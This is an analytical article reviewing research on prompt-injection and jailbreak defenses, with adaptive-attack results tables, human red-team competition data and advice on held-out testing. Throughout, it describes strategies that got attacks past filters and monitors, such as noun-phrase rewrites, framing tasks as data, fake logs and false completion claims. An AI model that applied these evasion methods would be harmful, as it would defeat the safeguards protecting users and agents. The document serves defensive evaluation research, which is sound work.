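No single test suits all 12 defenses, so Nasr and colleagues mostly followed the test in each defense's original paper. They attacked eight of them on AgentDojo, a simulated office where an AI agent handles email, files, chat and travel bookings, and some of the content it reads contains injected instructions. They used 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers, which defend against jailbreaks, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For StruQ and Data Sentinel, they used simpler tests without tools, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a set phrase or do a different task from the one the user gave it.

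| Defense | Type | Test | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | HarmBench | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | HarmBench | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Set-phrase test | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | AgentDojo | 5% (developers reported 2%) | 96% |
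| Protect AI | Filter | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | OpenPromptInjection | Near zero (developers' figure) | Over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | AgentDojo | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The static AgentDojo figures come from a single attack template supplied with the benchmark, so the three defenses marked with a dash have no static figure. Most of the AgentDojo rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. MetaSecAlign is itself a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, and the MELON row uses the original Llama 3.3 70B. Data Sentinel's developers counted the attacks that their detector missed, while Nasr and colleagues measured how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task,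 so neither figure is strictly an attack success rate.

Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had an ASR as low as 1%, compared with over 95% for their search. But the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting and Model Armor lowered the static ASR only from 30% to 28%, and PromptGuard lowered it to 26%. Running the template on Gemini with and without these three defenses would have shown that they did very little, even without an adaptive attack.

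The static test was much more misleading about MetaSecAlign. Its added training cut the original Llama model's attack success rate from 35% to 5% on the static test, but only from 100% to 96% under the adaptive search. The static test also made PIGuard look perfect, but the search beat it in 71% of scenarios.

GPT-5 Mini, another of the underlying models, had a static ASR of 0% with no added defense, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A team that put any of these filters in front of GPT-5 Mini and reran the template would have recorded a 0% ASR that was not due to the filter. Testing the undefended product first, as Braintrust recommends for every new test case, would have revealed this.

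Some of the gap between the two columns comes from the number of attempts. AgentDojo scores one attempt per case, while the search could make up to 800. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, the template succeeded in 30% of cases, and the search needed a median of 13 queries. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, at least one of 13 would succeed about 99% of the time, so repetition might explain much of that result. It can't explain the increase from 0% to 71% against PIGuard, because a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so the search had to change the text to succeed.

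### Why changing the text was enough

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why adaptive attacks get past injection defenses of all four types. Each defense accepts or blocks the text an agent retrieves based only on certain features of that text, such as its wording, its delimiters or the behavior it causes in a trial run. The attacker writes the text and so has a lot of control over those features. If a defense blocks one text, the attacker can look for another that has features the defense accepts and still makes the agent do the attacker's task. None of these defenses checks whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for.

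Prompt defenses rely on the model's ability to follow the developer's added instructions, and attackers exploit that same ability. A search by He and colleagues got past these defenses by presenting the injected task as urgent data that the assistant was supposed to pass on. This attack complied with the added instructions about how to treat data. A program had fitted the wording of RPO, another prompt defense, to earlier jailbreaks, but Nasr and colleagues still beat it 98% of the time with a trained attacker and 96% with a gradient attack. One successful attack set the harmful request inside a spy story.

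The trained models learned to resist the kinds of attack in their training data. StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. A paper by He and colleagues describes an attack on this type of defense that rewrites the injected command as a first-person account of work already under way. The account contains no orders, so it lacks the features that the model had learned to ignore. The developers of all three defenses generated the training examples with a mixture of hand-written rules and optimization programs, before the attacker knew what the finished model would resist.

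Filters had a similar problem. He et al. found that rewriting an injection as a noun phrase, with no imperative verb, could get it past a classifier trained on commands. PIGuard held up best of the four filters, but it also blocked ordinary work, cutting the share of normal AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%. Nasr et al. doubt that it would keep its advantage over the other filters if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

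Data Sentinel and MELON are harder to fool with a change of wording, because they test what the text does to a model. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and it treats the text as safe if the model returns the key. The attack that beat it redefined the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it. For example, the attack presented judging the sentiment of a message as a step in deciding whether the message was spam. The target model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without any defense. The attacker beat MELON with text that had a harmless effect in one of MELON's two runs.

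Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in these attacks that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. The automated search tried encodings, other languages, unusual file formats, fake system logs and false claims that the task was complete. A large enough attack corpus might have contained all these strategies and still missed the version that worked on a particular product.

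### Human attackers against the same defenses

Nasr and colleagues ran a human competition alongside their automated attacks, with 40 challenges across ten models and five of the defenses. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON, and 123 on filters under the strictest setting.

These totals are better evidence of whether people could beat a defense than of how many ways they found to do it. Shorter attacks earned more points, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Participants therefore had a reason to keep trimming an attack that already worked, so the 265 successes may represent far fewer strategies.

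The success rate per submission is also hard to interpret. With MELON, the rate on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard and from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. A few skilled people resubmitting small variations of a successful attack would raise the rate, and many beginners would lower it, so these increases do not show that the two defenses helped attackers.

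The automated search failed on nearly a third of the 29 scenarios it shared with the competition, while people collectively succeeded on all of them. A regression suite drawn only from the search's attacks would therefore have had gaps that people could exploit. Not every scenario was easy for people, though. In the challenge that put Protect AI's filter in front of GPT-5, the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0% with or without the filter. The competition also scored attacks more strictly than Nasr and colleagues did in their main results, because it required an attack to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, and they counted only the attacker's.

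### Results from other tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had found a similar gap nine months earlier. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it on a random sample of user tasks from AgentDojo's Workspace environment, and measured the results on held-out user tasks. The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo had an attack success rate of 11%, and the strongest new attack reached 81%.

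This is a cleaner comparison than most of the AgentDojo rows in the table. The red teamers could not revise an attack for the tasks it would be scored on, so the 70-point rise came from fitting the attack to the model. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, which the red teamers had not used to develop them. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the environment an agent works in.

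In a separate CAISI measurement of repeated attempts, the average ASR across five attacker tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in how much damage they would do. One sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another downloaded and ran a malicious program. The average can hide a high ASR on the most dangerous task.

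Google DeepMind tested eight defenses for its own model, Gemini 2.0, against both static and adaptive attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper shares seven authors with *The Attacker Moves Second*, so it is not a fully independent check. In the main comparison, the attacker shares a calendar event containing hidden instructions, and the user asks Gemini to summarize it. The attack succeeds if Gemini writes the user's passport number into the event, where the attacker can read it.

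Shi and colleagues used three attack programs. TAP has a language model rewrite attacks and keeps the ones that come closest to the desired action. Actor-Critic pairs a model that suggests attacks with another that suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to an attack and keeps those that make success more likely. The researchers tuned each program's attacks on one set of invented conversations, then measured its best attack on a separate set with different passport numbers. They did this twice for each defense, tuning the non-adaptive attacks on Gemini without the defense and the adaptive attacks on Gemini with it. The table gives the highest ASR that any of the three programs reached.

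| Defense | What it does | Non-adaptive ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes injections to the model, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as untrusted | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords retrieved text before Gemini reads it | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
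| Perplexity filter | Blocks statistically unusual text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Has the model check its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Compares the response with the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The non-adaptive attacks here were much stronger than an old template, because the attack programs had already fitted them to Gemini 2.0. Adapting them to the defense still helped in most cases. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and attack program. The largest rise in success rate was for Actor-Critic against Spotlighting, from 18% to 82.4%.

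For two defenses, the highest ASR fell when the attacker adapted. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses gave the attack programs a poor signal to follow without making the model safer. Machine-learning researchers had seen the same effect in defenses for image classifiers. An attacker can use whichever attack works, so 68.2% is a better measure of the retrieved-data classifier's ASR than 14.8%. This is also a reason to keep rerunning stored attacks after adopting adaptive testing. Shi and colleagues recommend measuring every defense against both stored and adaptive attacks.

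Two defenses, the user-instruction classifier and the Warning defense, held up against all three programs in both tests. The classifier receives only the user's request and the model's response, not the attacker's text, and checks whether the response plausibly follows from the request. He and colleagues found this check missing from the defenses they studied. With the Warning defense, an instruction never to reveal private data would interfere when a user wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues caution that both defenses may overfit to the test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action. An attack spread over several actions might be harder for them to stop.

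Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. Shi and colleagues first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The ASR was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they ran TAP directly against Gemini 2.5, the ASR was 53.6% in an email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. They write that the replayed attacks alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. The 18% and 94.6% figures cover different sets of tasks, so the difference between them does not measure the overestimate exactly.

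Across the two scenarios and three attack programs, the new model's ASR averaged about 47 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.0's. But the training helped much less against TAP, the strongest attack, when the tool was unfamiliar. TAP's ASR fell by 46 points in the email scenario, whose tool Google had included in the training, and by only about five in the calendar scenario, whose tool it had left out.

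He and colleagues also found a gap on smaller models. They tested seven defenses against static attacks and six adaptive ones, and took the highest ASR for each. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average was 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. On a Llama model with 8 billion, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well on the static tests, but their ASR reached up to 50% under adaptive attack. The static attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40, which the researchers had picked from the more vulnerable cases to save money. Static attacks would probably have succeeded more often on those 40 too, so the true gap may be smaller.

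*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defenses tested. It also reports that Nasr and colleagues achieved a success rate above 90% against all 12 defenses they tested. That is an overstatement, because the success rate against PIGuard, one of the 12, never exceeded 71% on any of the four models.

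### Objections to testing with strong attackers

The automated search received each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. Nasr and colleagues justify such advantages in general by adopting Kerckhoffs's assumption of an informed attacker. Access to the scores is realistic for a filter like PromptGuard, since anyone can run a copy and read them, but less clearly so for Model Armor, which is proprietary. The people in the competition got no scores, though they could watch the agent's reasoning, and they still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. The results don't show how much lower the search's ASR would have been without the scores.

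A second complaint is that the attackers had too much computing power. Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. Their results suggest the search did not need a huge budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defense, 30 with Protect AI's filter and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate how much the defenses slowed it down. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create. The trained attackers used against defenses such as StruQ would cost more.

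The objection is stronger for GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, well below its usual rate. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per scenario, would produce a high ASR here too, but they did not test this. More recent models may also be harder to attack. Gemini 4 Argon's 34% in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues is far below the 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two tests used different scenarios and attackers.

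Real services can also limit how often an account sends requests, look for suspicious patterns and ban users. Shi and colleagues left out such controls so that their attacks would not depend on one product. TAP made between 540 and 3,780 queries to find its best attack on each defended version of Gemini 2.0, and a provider might notice an account that kept sending itself nearly identical malicious invitations. But the attacker can practice on a separate account and send the victim only the finished message. Shi and colleagues tested each attack on conversations they had not used to develop it, so their ASR already measures how often the finished message works.

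An attacker who wanted to avoid the provider could practice on a different model. The attacks might then work less often, as the fall from 92% to 18% between two versions of Gemini suggests. None of these studies measured how many attackers a provider would catch during practice, so the objection about bans remains open. That objection applies much less to models and filters that attackers can download, since no provider sees the failed attempts.

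Nasr and colleagues concede that their figures can't be used to compare one defense with another. The tests, underlying models and attack methods varied, and for each defense the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to succeed. The table therefore doesn't show that RPO, at 98%, is weaker than Protect AI, at 90%. Their main claim, that each defense fails against some adaptive attacker, doesn't depend on such comparisons. They checked all the attacks by hand to make sure the successes were not scoring errors. Because the 12 defenses are not a random sample, we can't infer from the results what share of all defenses would fail.

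Companies usually combine several defenses, while this study mainly tested them one at a time. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got through combinations of filters, and that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem. Some of their tests paired a trained model with another defense. With PIGuard, the search attack succeeded 61% of the time on the original Llama 3.3 70B and 64% on MetaSecAlign, so the extra training made no measurable difference there. Shi and colleagues got a much better result by adding the Warning defense to Gemini 2.5, which cut TAP's ASR in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning had already limited the ASR to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it probably accounts for most of the reduction in the combination as well. A combination's robustness seems to depend more on having one good layer than on the number of layers, but these few pairs are not enough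 to settle the question.

The study also left out an important type of defense, systems such as CaMeL that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that the text can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks. An agent can't plan every step in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the latest email requests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems. The attacker in this protocol knows the rules and tries to fake where a piece of data came from and to talk the user into approving a harmful action.

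Some evidence suggests that checks outside the model can withstand adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine versions of a system. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which examined each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can look for a secret the developer has specified in advance, but a similar check would be much harder to write for a harmful answer that could take any form. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing systems like CaMeL in scenarios where the agent's next step partly depends on what it reads, since only those give an attacker a chance.

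## Testing on attacks kept out of development

An adaptive attack takes skilled people or many queries, so few teams can run one after every change. An easier check is to keep some attacks away from everyone who works on the fix and use them only for testing. These attacks are a held-out set as long as nobody has used them to build, tune or choose the defense. A team can learn different things from the score depending on which attacks it held out.

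### What a team can hold out

The team behind the browser assistant might have 1,000 stored attacks. It could set aside 200 at random, every attack that claims the user's task is already complete, or every attack from one public dataset. Each choice measures a different part of the gap between the suite's ASR and an attacker's. That gap comes from new wordings, new strategies and adaptive search.

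| Held out | What is new in the test | Part of the gap it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | The exact text | New wordings, often only slight ones |
| A whole strategy | The way the attack works | New strategies |
| A whole dataset | The authors, the format and some strategies | New wordings and strategies together |
| A task domain | The tool or type of document that carries the attack | None directly, but it shows whether the fix depends on the setting |
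| Attacks found after a cut-off date | Whatever attackers have come up with since | New wordings and strategies, in the mix that attackers produced |
| Attacks by an independent team | Ideas that the developers did not have | New strategies, and adaptive search if the team can work on the current product |

The setting matters because a fix may not carry over to an unfamiliar tool, as Google found with Gemini 2.5.

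A cut-off date works only if it falls after the team's last fix and after the training data of every model involved ends. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, met part of this condition by using a Llama model to judge attacks from AgentDojo, the simulated office. The model's training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out, so it can't have memorized the benchmark's attacks. That data could still have covered older attacks that use the same strategies.

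To hold out a strategy, a team has to know which attacks use it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, offers a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, labeled by source and tactic. A source can be a dataset, a collection of datasets or an attack method, so leaving one out doesn't guarantee that its strategies are missing from the rest.

### Why a random split measures little

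Suppose a program generates 1,000 attacks from five templates, 200 from each, and the team holds out 200 attacks at random for testing. About 40 attacks from each template go into the test set, and about 160 remain for development. A filter that learns to recognize the five templates will do well on both sets. The team will see nearly equal scores and may conclude that the filter generalizes, although the test included only templates that were also used in development.

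Some public collections are even more repetitive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, describes a released set of attacks that share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string added at the end. The paper rebuilds the set with 850 different requests. Researchers can use the new version to test whether a detector works on other requests, but all 850 attacks are still constructed the same way.

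Near-copies also make a result look more precise than it is, because 200 variations on one prompt provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated prompts. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which tests a security gateway for AI agents, handles this by sorting prompts into lineage groups and keeping each group on one side of the split. In *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) group texts that share at least 80% of their five-character sequences. They score the detector once with a random split and once with the groups kept together, and use the difference to estimate how much near-copies inflate the result. Their headline figure still comes from the random split. Grouping by shared characters also can't link two attacks that use the same strategy in different words.

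Two papers from one Australian research team contain both a good test of new strategies and a much weaker one. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 harmful requests with each of three jailbreak strategies. LlamaGuard-8B, a filter from Meta, blocked 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those inside a role-play template, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The underlying requests were the same each time, so the strategies caused the drop, not harder subject matter.

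In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 1,879 requests and ten strategies. LlamaGuard's block rate fell from 82% to 57%, and OpenAI's Moderation filter's from 77% to 39%.

The researchers then built DecipherGuard, an improved version of LlamaGuard, and reported that it blocked 94% of jailbreaks (92% elsewhere in the paper). They had split the attacks at random within each strategy, using 940 for training and 15,032 for the test, so the training data included about 94 examples of every strategy in the test. Many of the harmful requests probably overlapped too. If the draws for the ten strategies were independent, about 37% of the test attacks used a request that also appeared in the training data under another strategy (1 − 0.95⁹).

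DecipherGuard also decodes suspicious text before the filter reads it, and its three decoders match three of the ten strategies in the test: Base64, a letter-shifting cipher, and translation into Zulu. Its language detector supports 75 languages, but the published procedure translates a prompt only if it is in Zulu. The 94% is a fair measure of how well DecipherGuard handles ten known strategies. To estimate how well it would handle a new one, the researchers could have left one of the ten out of training, built no decoder for it, and then tested DecipherGuard on it.

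AdaptiveGuard, the team's other filter, updates itself whenever it meets an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The researchers held out 50 attacks of each type and updated the filter on the others, one at a time. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best score on the held-out attacks. Learning a template from two examples is useful for a product under attack, but it also suggests that the held-out attacks closely resembled the ones used for updating, so the score is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a new strategy. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary questions, so the test couldn't show whether the updated filter now blocks harmless requests that use an attack's template.

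### Ten filters on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guardrail filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The most accurate filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

The table shows four of the filters. The first two columns of figures give Young's results, which count both blocking a harmful prompt and allowing a harmless one as correct. The last two estimate the share of harmful prompts each filter caught. These estimates are based on Young's published totals and the assumption that each filter was as accurate on the new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

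| Filter | Public, all prompts | New, all prompts | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |

Harmless prompts make some of the gaps look larger than they are. They make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points, even though it wasn't fitted to either set. This explains most of the 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which let nearly everything through. It doesn't explain the results for Qwen3Guard-8B or WildGuard-7B, which caught a far smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than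 in the public one.

Young's printed counts also contain an error. The rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total, and the extra 100 prompts are all harmless. The estimates above use the stated totals, which match the counts in Young's error analysis.

A bigger problem is that the new prompts differ in kind from the public ones. Most of the public benchmark's harmful prompts are open requests for something forbidden, while many of the new ones are framed as academic research or a corporate security exercise. Even within the public data, the error rate varied widely with the kind of prompt. Averaged over all ten filters, it was between 9% and 28% on the categories from JailbreakBench, but 57% on jailbreaks that people posted online in 2022 and 2023. Both sets were public, so novelty can't explain that difference.

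Some of the new prompts may also have debatable labels. One example in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many companies would want their assistant to answer. The people who labeled the new prompts agreed closely, but the filters' developers may have intended a different policy. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may favor attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. The small sample adds about eight points of uncertainty, which is too little to explain the 57-point drop.

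Young recommends judging filters by how well they generalize rather than by overall accuracy, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B best because its gap was only 6.5 points. But this filter caught only about half of the harmful prompts, whether old or new, and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. A small gap doesn't guarantee that a filter catches new attacks or lets harmless prompts through, since random guessing would produce no gap at all. A buyer needs to know the score on new attacks and the false positive rate.

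The paper suggests that some developers' training data may have contained the public prompts, but says this is unproven. The filters may instead have learned the style of public benchmarks without seeing these particular prompts, or the new prompts may just be harder. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by writing new prompts in the same way as the public ones, or by searching the training data for the public prompts.

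### Leaving out whole datasets

A team without the time to write new attacks can test on existing datasets, keeping one out of development at a time. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The test was of a classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Fomin measured the classifier's performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

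When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier's AUC was 0.997. When the test dataset was left out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912. Given pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, the classifier ranked about 3 in 1,000 wrongly in the first test and about 88 in 1,000 in the second. Fomin found similar drops with three other language models, and the largest was 16.5 points.

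One likely reason is that a classifier can learn which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could get many prompts right by recognizing, for instance, the layout of an old corporate email. A second classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to these shortcuts. In a related classifier, removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the result because other features took their place.

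The average also hides large differences between datasets. When Fomin left one injection dataset out of training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Fomin then left out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71% with one dataset left out and 45% with the whole category left out. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one more point. A team that leaves out one dataset may still be testing on a familiar category, which can raise measured accuracy a lot or hardly at all.

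Liu examined the training data that Young could only speculate about. The study tested 15 released detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark called BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

Another comparison suggests a cause other than memorization for that result. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in the InjecAgent collection, this time as short standalone prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in simulated shop records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not. Training on an attack's text did not help when the text appeared in an unfamiliar kind of document. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were absent from the training data, and the search for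 copies found only exact ones. Still, Liu makes a good case that detectors work on inputs that look like their training inputs, whether or not the attacks are new.

Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on agent tasks, supports this view. Its developers trained it on the kind of text that agents read, and Liu found no overlap between that text and any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections and all of those in the shop records, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Across all the detectors, rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated. A team choosing a filter should therefore hold out attacks in the format that its own product reads.

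Harmless test examples need the same care as attacks. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a message confirming a password change, and would have stopped about 60% of ordinary tasks. This fits the sharp drop in completed tasks that Nasr and colleagues saw with the same filter. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes harmless prompts with attack-like wording to make one of its held-out tests harder.

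Some detectors pass tests on attack strategies they have not seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family, with no false positives. All four families have the same narrow goal, so they probably share features. The result may not carry over to filters for harmful requests in general, which are harder to detect.

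None of these tests includes an attacker who revises an attack after seeing it fail, so a good held-out score doesn't measure how well a defense resists such an attacker. Fomin warns that a classifier whose performance drops only slightly on unseen datasets may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it, and Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds for the same reason.

### How a held-out set wears out

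A held-out set loses value each time a team uses its scores to make a decision. Suppose a team writes 20 fixes for the same weakness, and each would block 90% of attacks like those in the held-out set. It tests them all on the same 200 held-out attacks and ships the one with the best score.

Each fix should block 180 attacks on average, but scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 scores will on average be nearly 1.9 standard deviations, or about 4 points, above the true rate. Even if nobody on the team has ever seen a held-out attack, the team will report a pass rate of about 94% and an ASR of about 6%, when the true ASR is 10%.

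The error depends more on the number of attacks than on the number of fixes. With 200 equally good fixes instead of 20, the best score would be 5 to 6 points too high. With 2,000 attacks and 20 fixes, it would be only about 1.2 points too high. The error is also smaller when the fixes are small variations on one another, because they tend to fail on the same attacks. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the error falls from 4 points to about 2.

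The team can correct this error by testing the winning fix once on fresh attacks. It can't subtract 4 points from the score instead, because real fixes differ in quality and the best score may partly reflect a better fix.

Reading the failed attacks weakens the test more than comparing scores does. Suppose a fix blocks 180 of the 200 attacks, and an engineer reads the other 20 and writes rules that block 15 of them. The pass rate rises from 90% to 97.5%, but the rate on new attacks may hardly change. The 200 attacks have become another regression suite. Hiding the individual results helps, but people can also overfit to a total score, as programming students did in the experiment by Smith and colleagues.

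### Ways to reuse a test, and evidence that reuse can be harmless

Statisticians have worked out how to get more use from a held-out set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, describe a program that stands between the analyst and the hidden data. Applied to attack testing, it would work like this:

1. The team submits a fix, and the program scores it on both the development attacks and the hidden ones.
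2. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the development score, so the team learns little about the hidden attacks.
3. If the scores differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added.
4. Each time the program reports such a difference, it uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the team needs new hidden attacks.

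The noise makes it hard to work out how a fix did on any particular attack. The team can ask many questions as long as its development scores mostly match the hidden scores, because only disagreements between the two use up the budget. With just 200 hidden attacks, though, the noise could hide a difference of several points. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the hidden cases are independent samples from a fixed population, but near-copies aren't independent, and the population changes when attackers change strategy.

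Reusing test images has done surprisingly little harm in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether years of comparing classifiers on the same public images had led to overfitting. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their classifiers to the old images, later improvements should have shrunk or disappeared on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new images were a little harder.

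*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking used another part that they had never seen. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, with little sign of serious overfitting.

These findings suggest that some drops on new prompts may have causes other than contamination or reuse. Even a careful attempt to copy an old test can by itself lower scores by more than ten points, and Young's new prompts were not meant to copy the public ones.

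The findings are less reassuring for a security team. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so choosing the best of 20 equally good classifiers with 90% accuracy would inflate the score by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Researchers also had no reason to write a special rule for each image their classifier got wrong, whereas security engineers fix individual failures as part of the job.

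The larger difference is that photographs don't change in response to a classifier. A classifier that fails on 2% of photographs will keep failing at about that rate in use, but an attacker who finds one of the 2% of attacks that a filter misses can send it every time. Careful reuse of a held-out set keeps its score accurate only for the population of attacks the set was drawn from, and that score can still be a poor forecast of the attack success rate a month later.

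### Rules for keeping test attacks hidden

Organizations that run public benchmarks have to let developers prepare for a test without revealing the test prompts. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a benchmark of how AI systems respond to hazardous requests. For the first version, it wrote 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 that it keeps hidden for official tests (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025). The published result is one of five grades, which gives developers much less to tune against than a list of failed prompts would.

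Comparing scores on the two sets can also reveal overfitting. If a system does much better on the practice prompts than on comparable hidden ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice set. With 12,000 prompts in each set, even a difference of one or two percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance, assuming the prompts are reasonably independent. A company with 200 hidden attacks could detect only a much larger difference.

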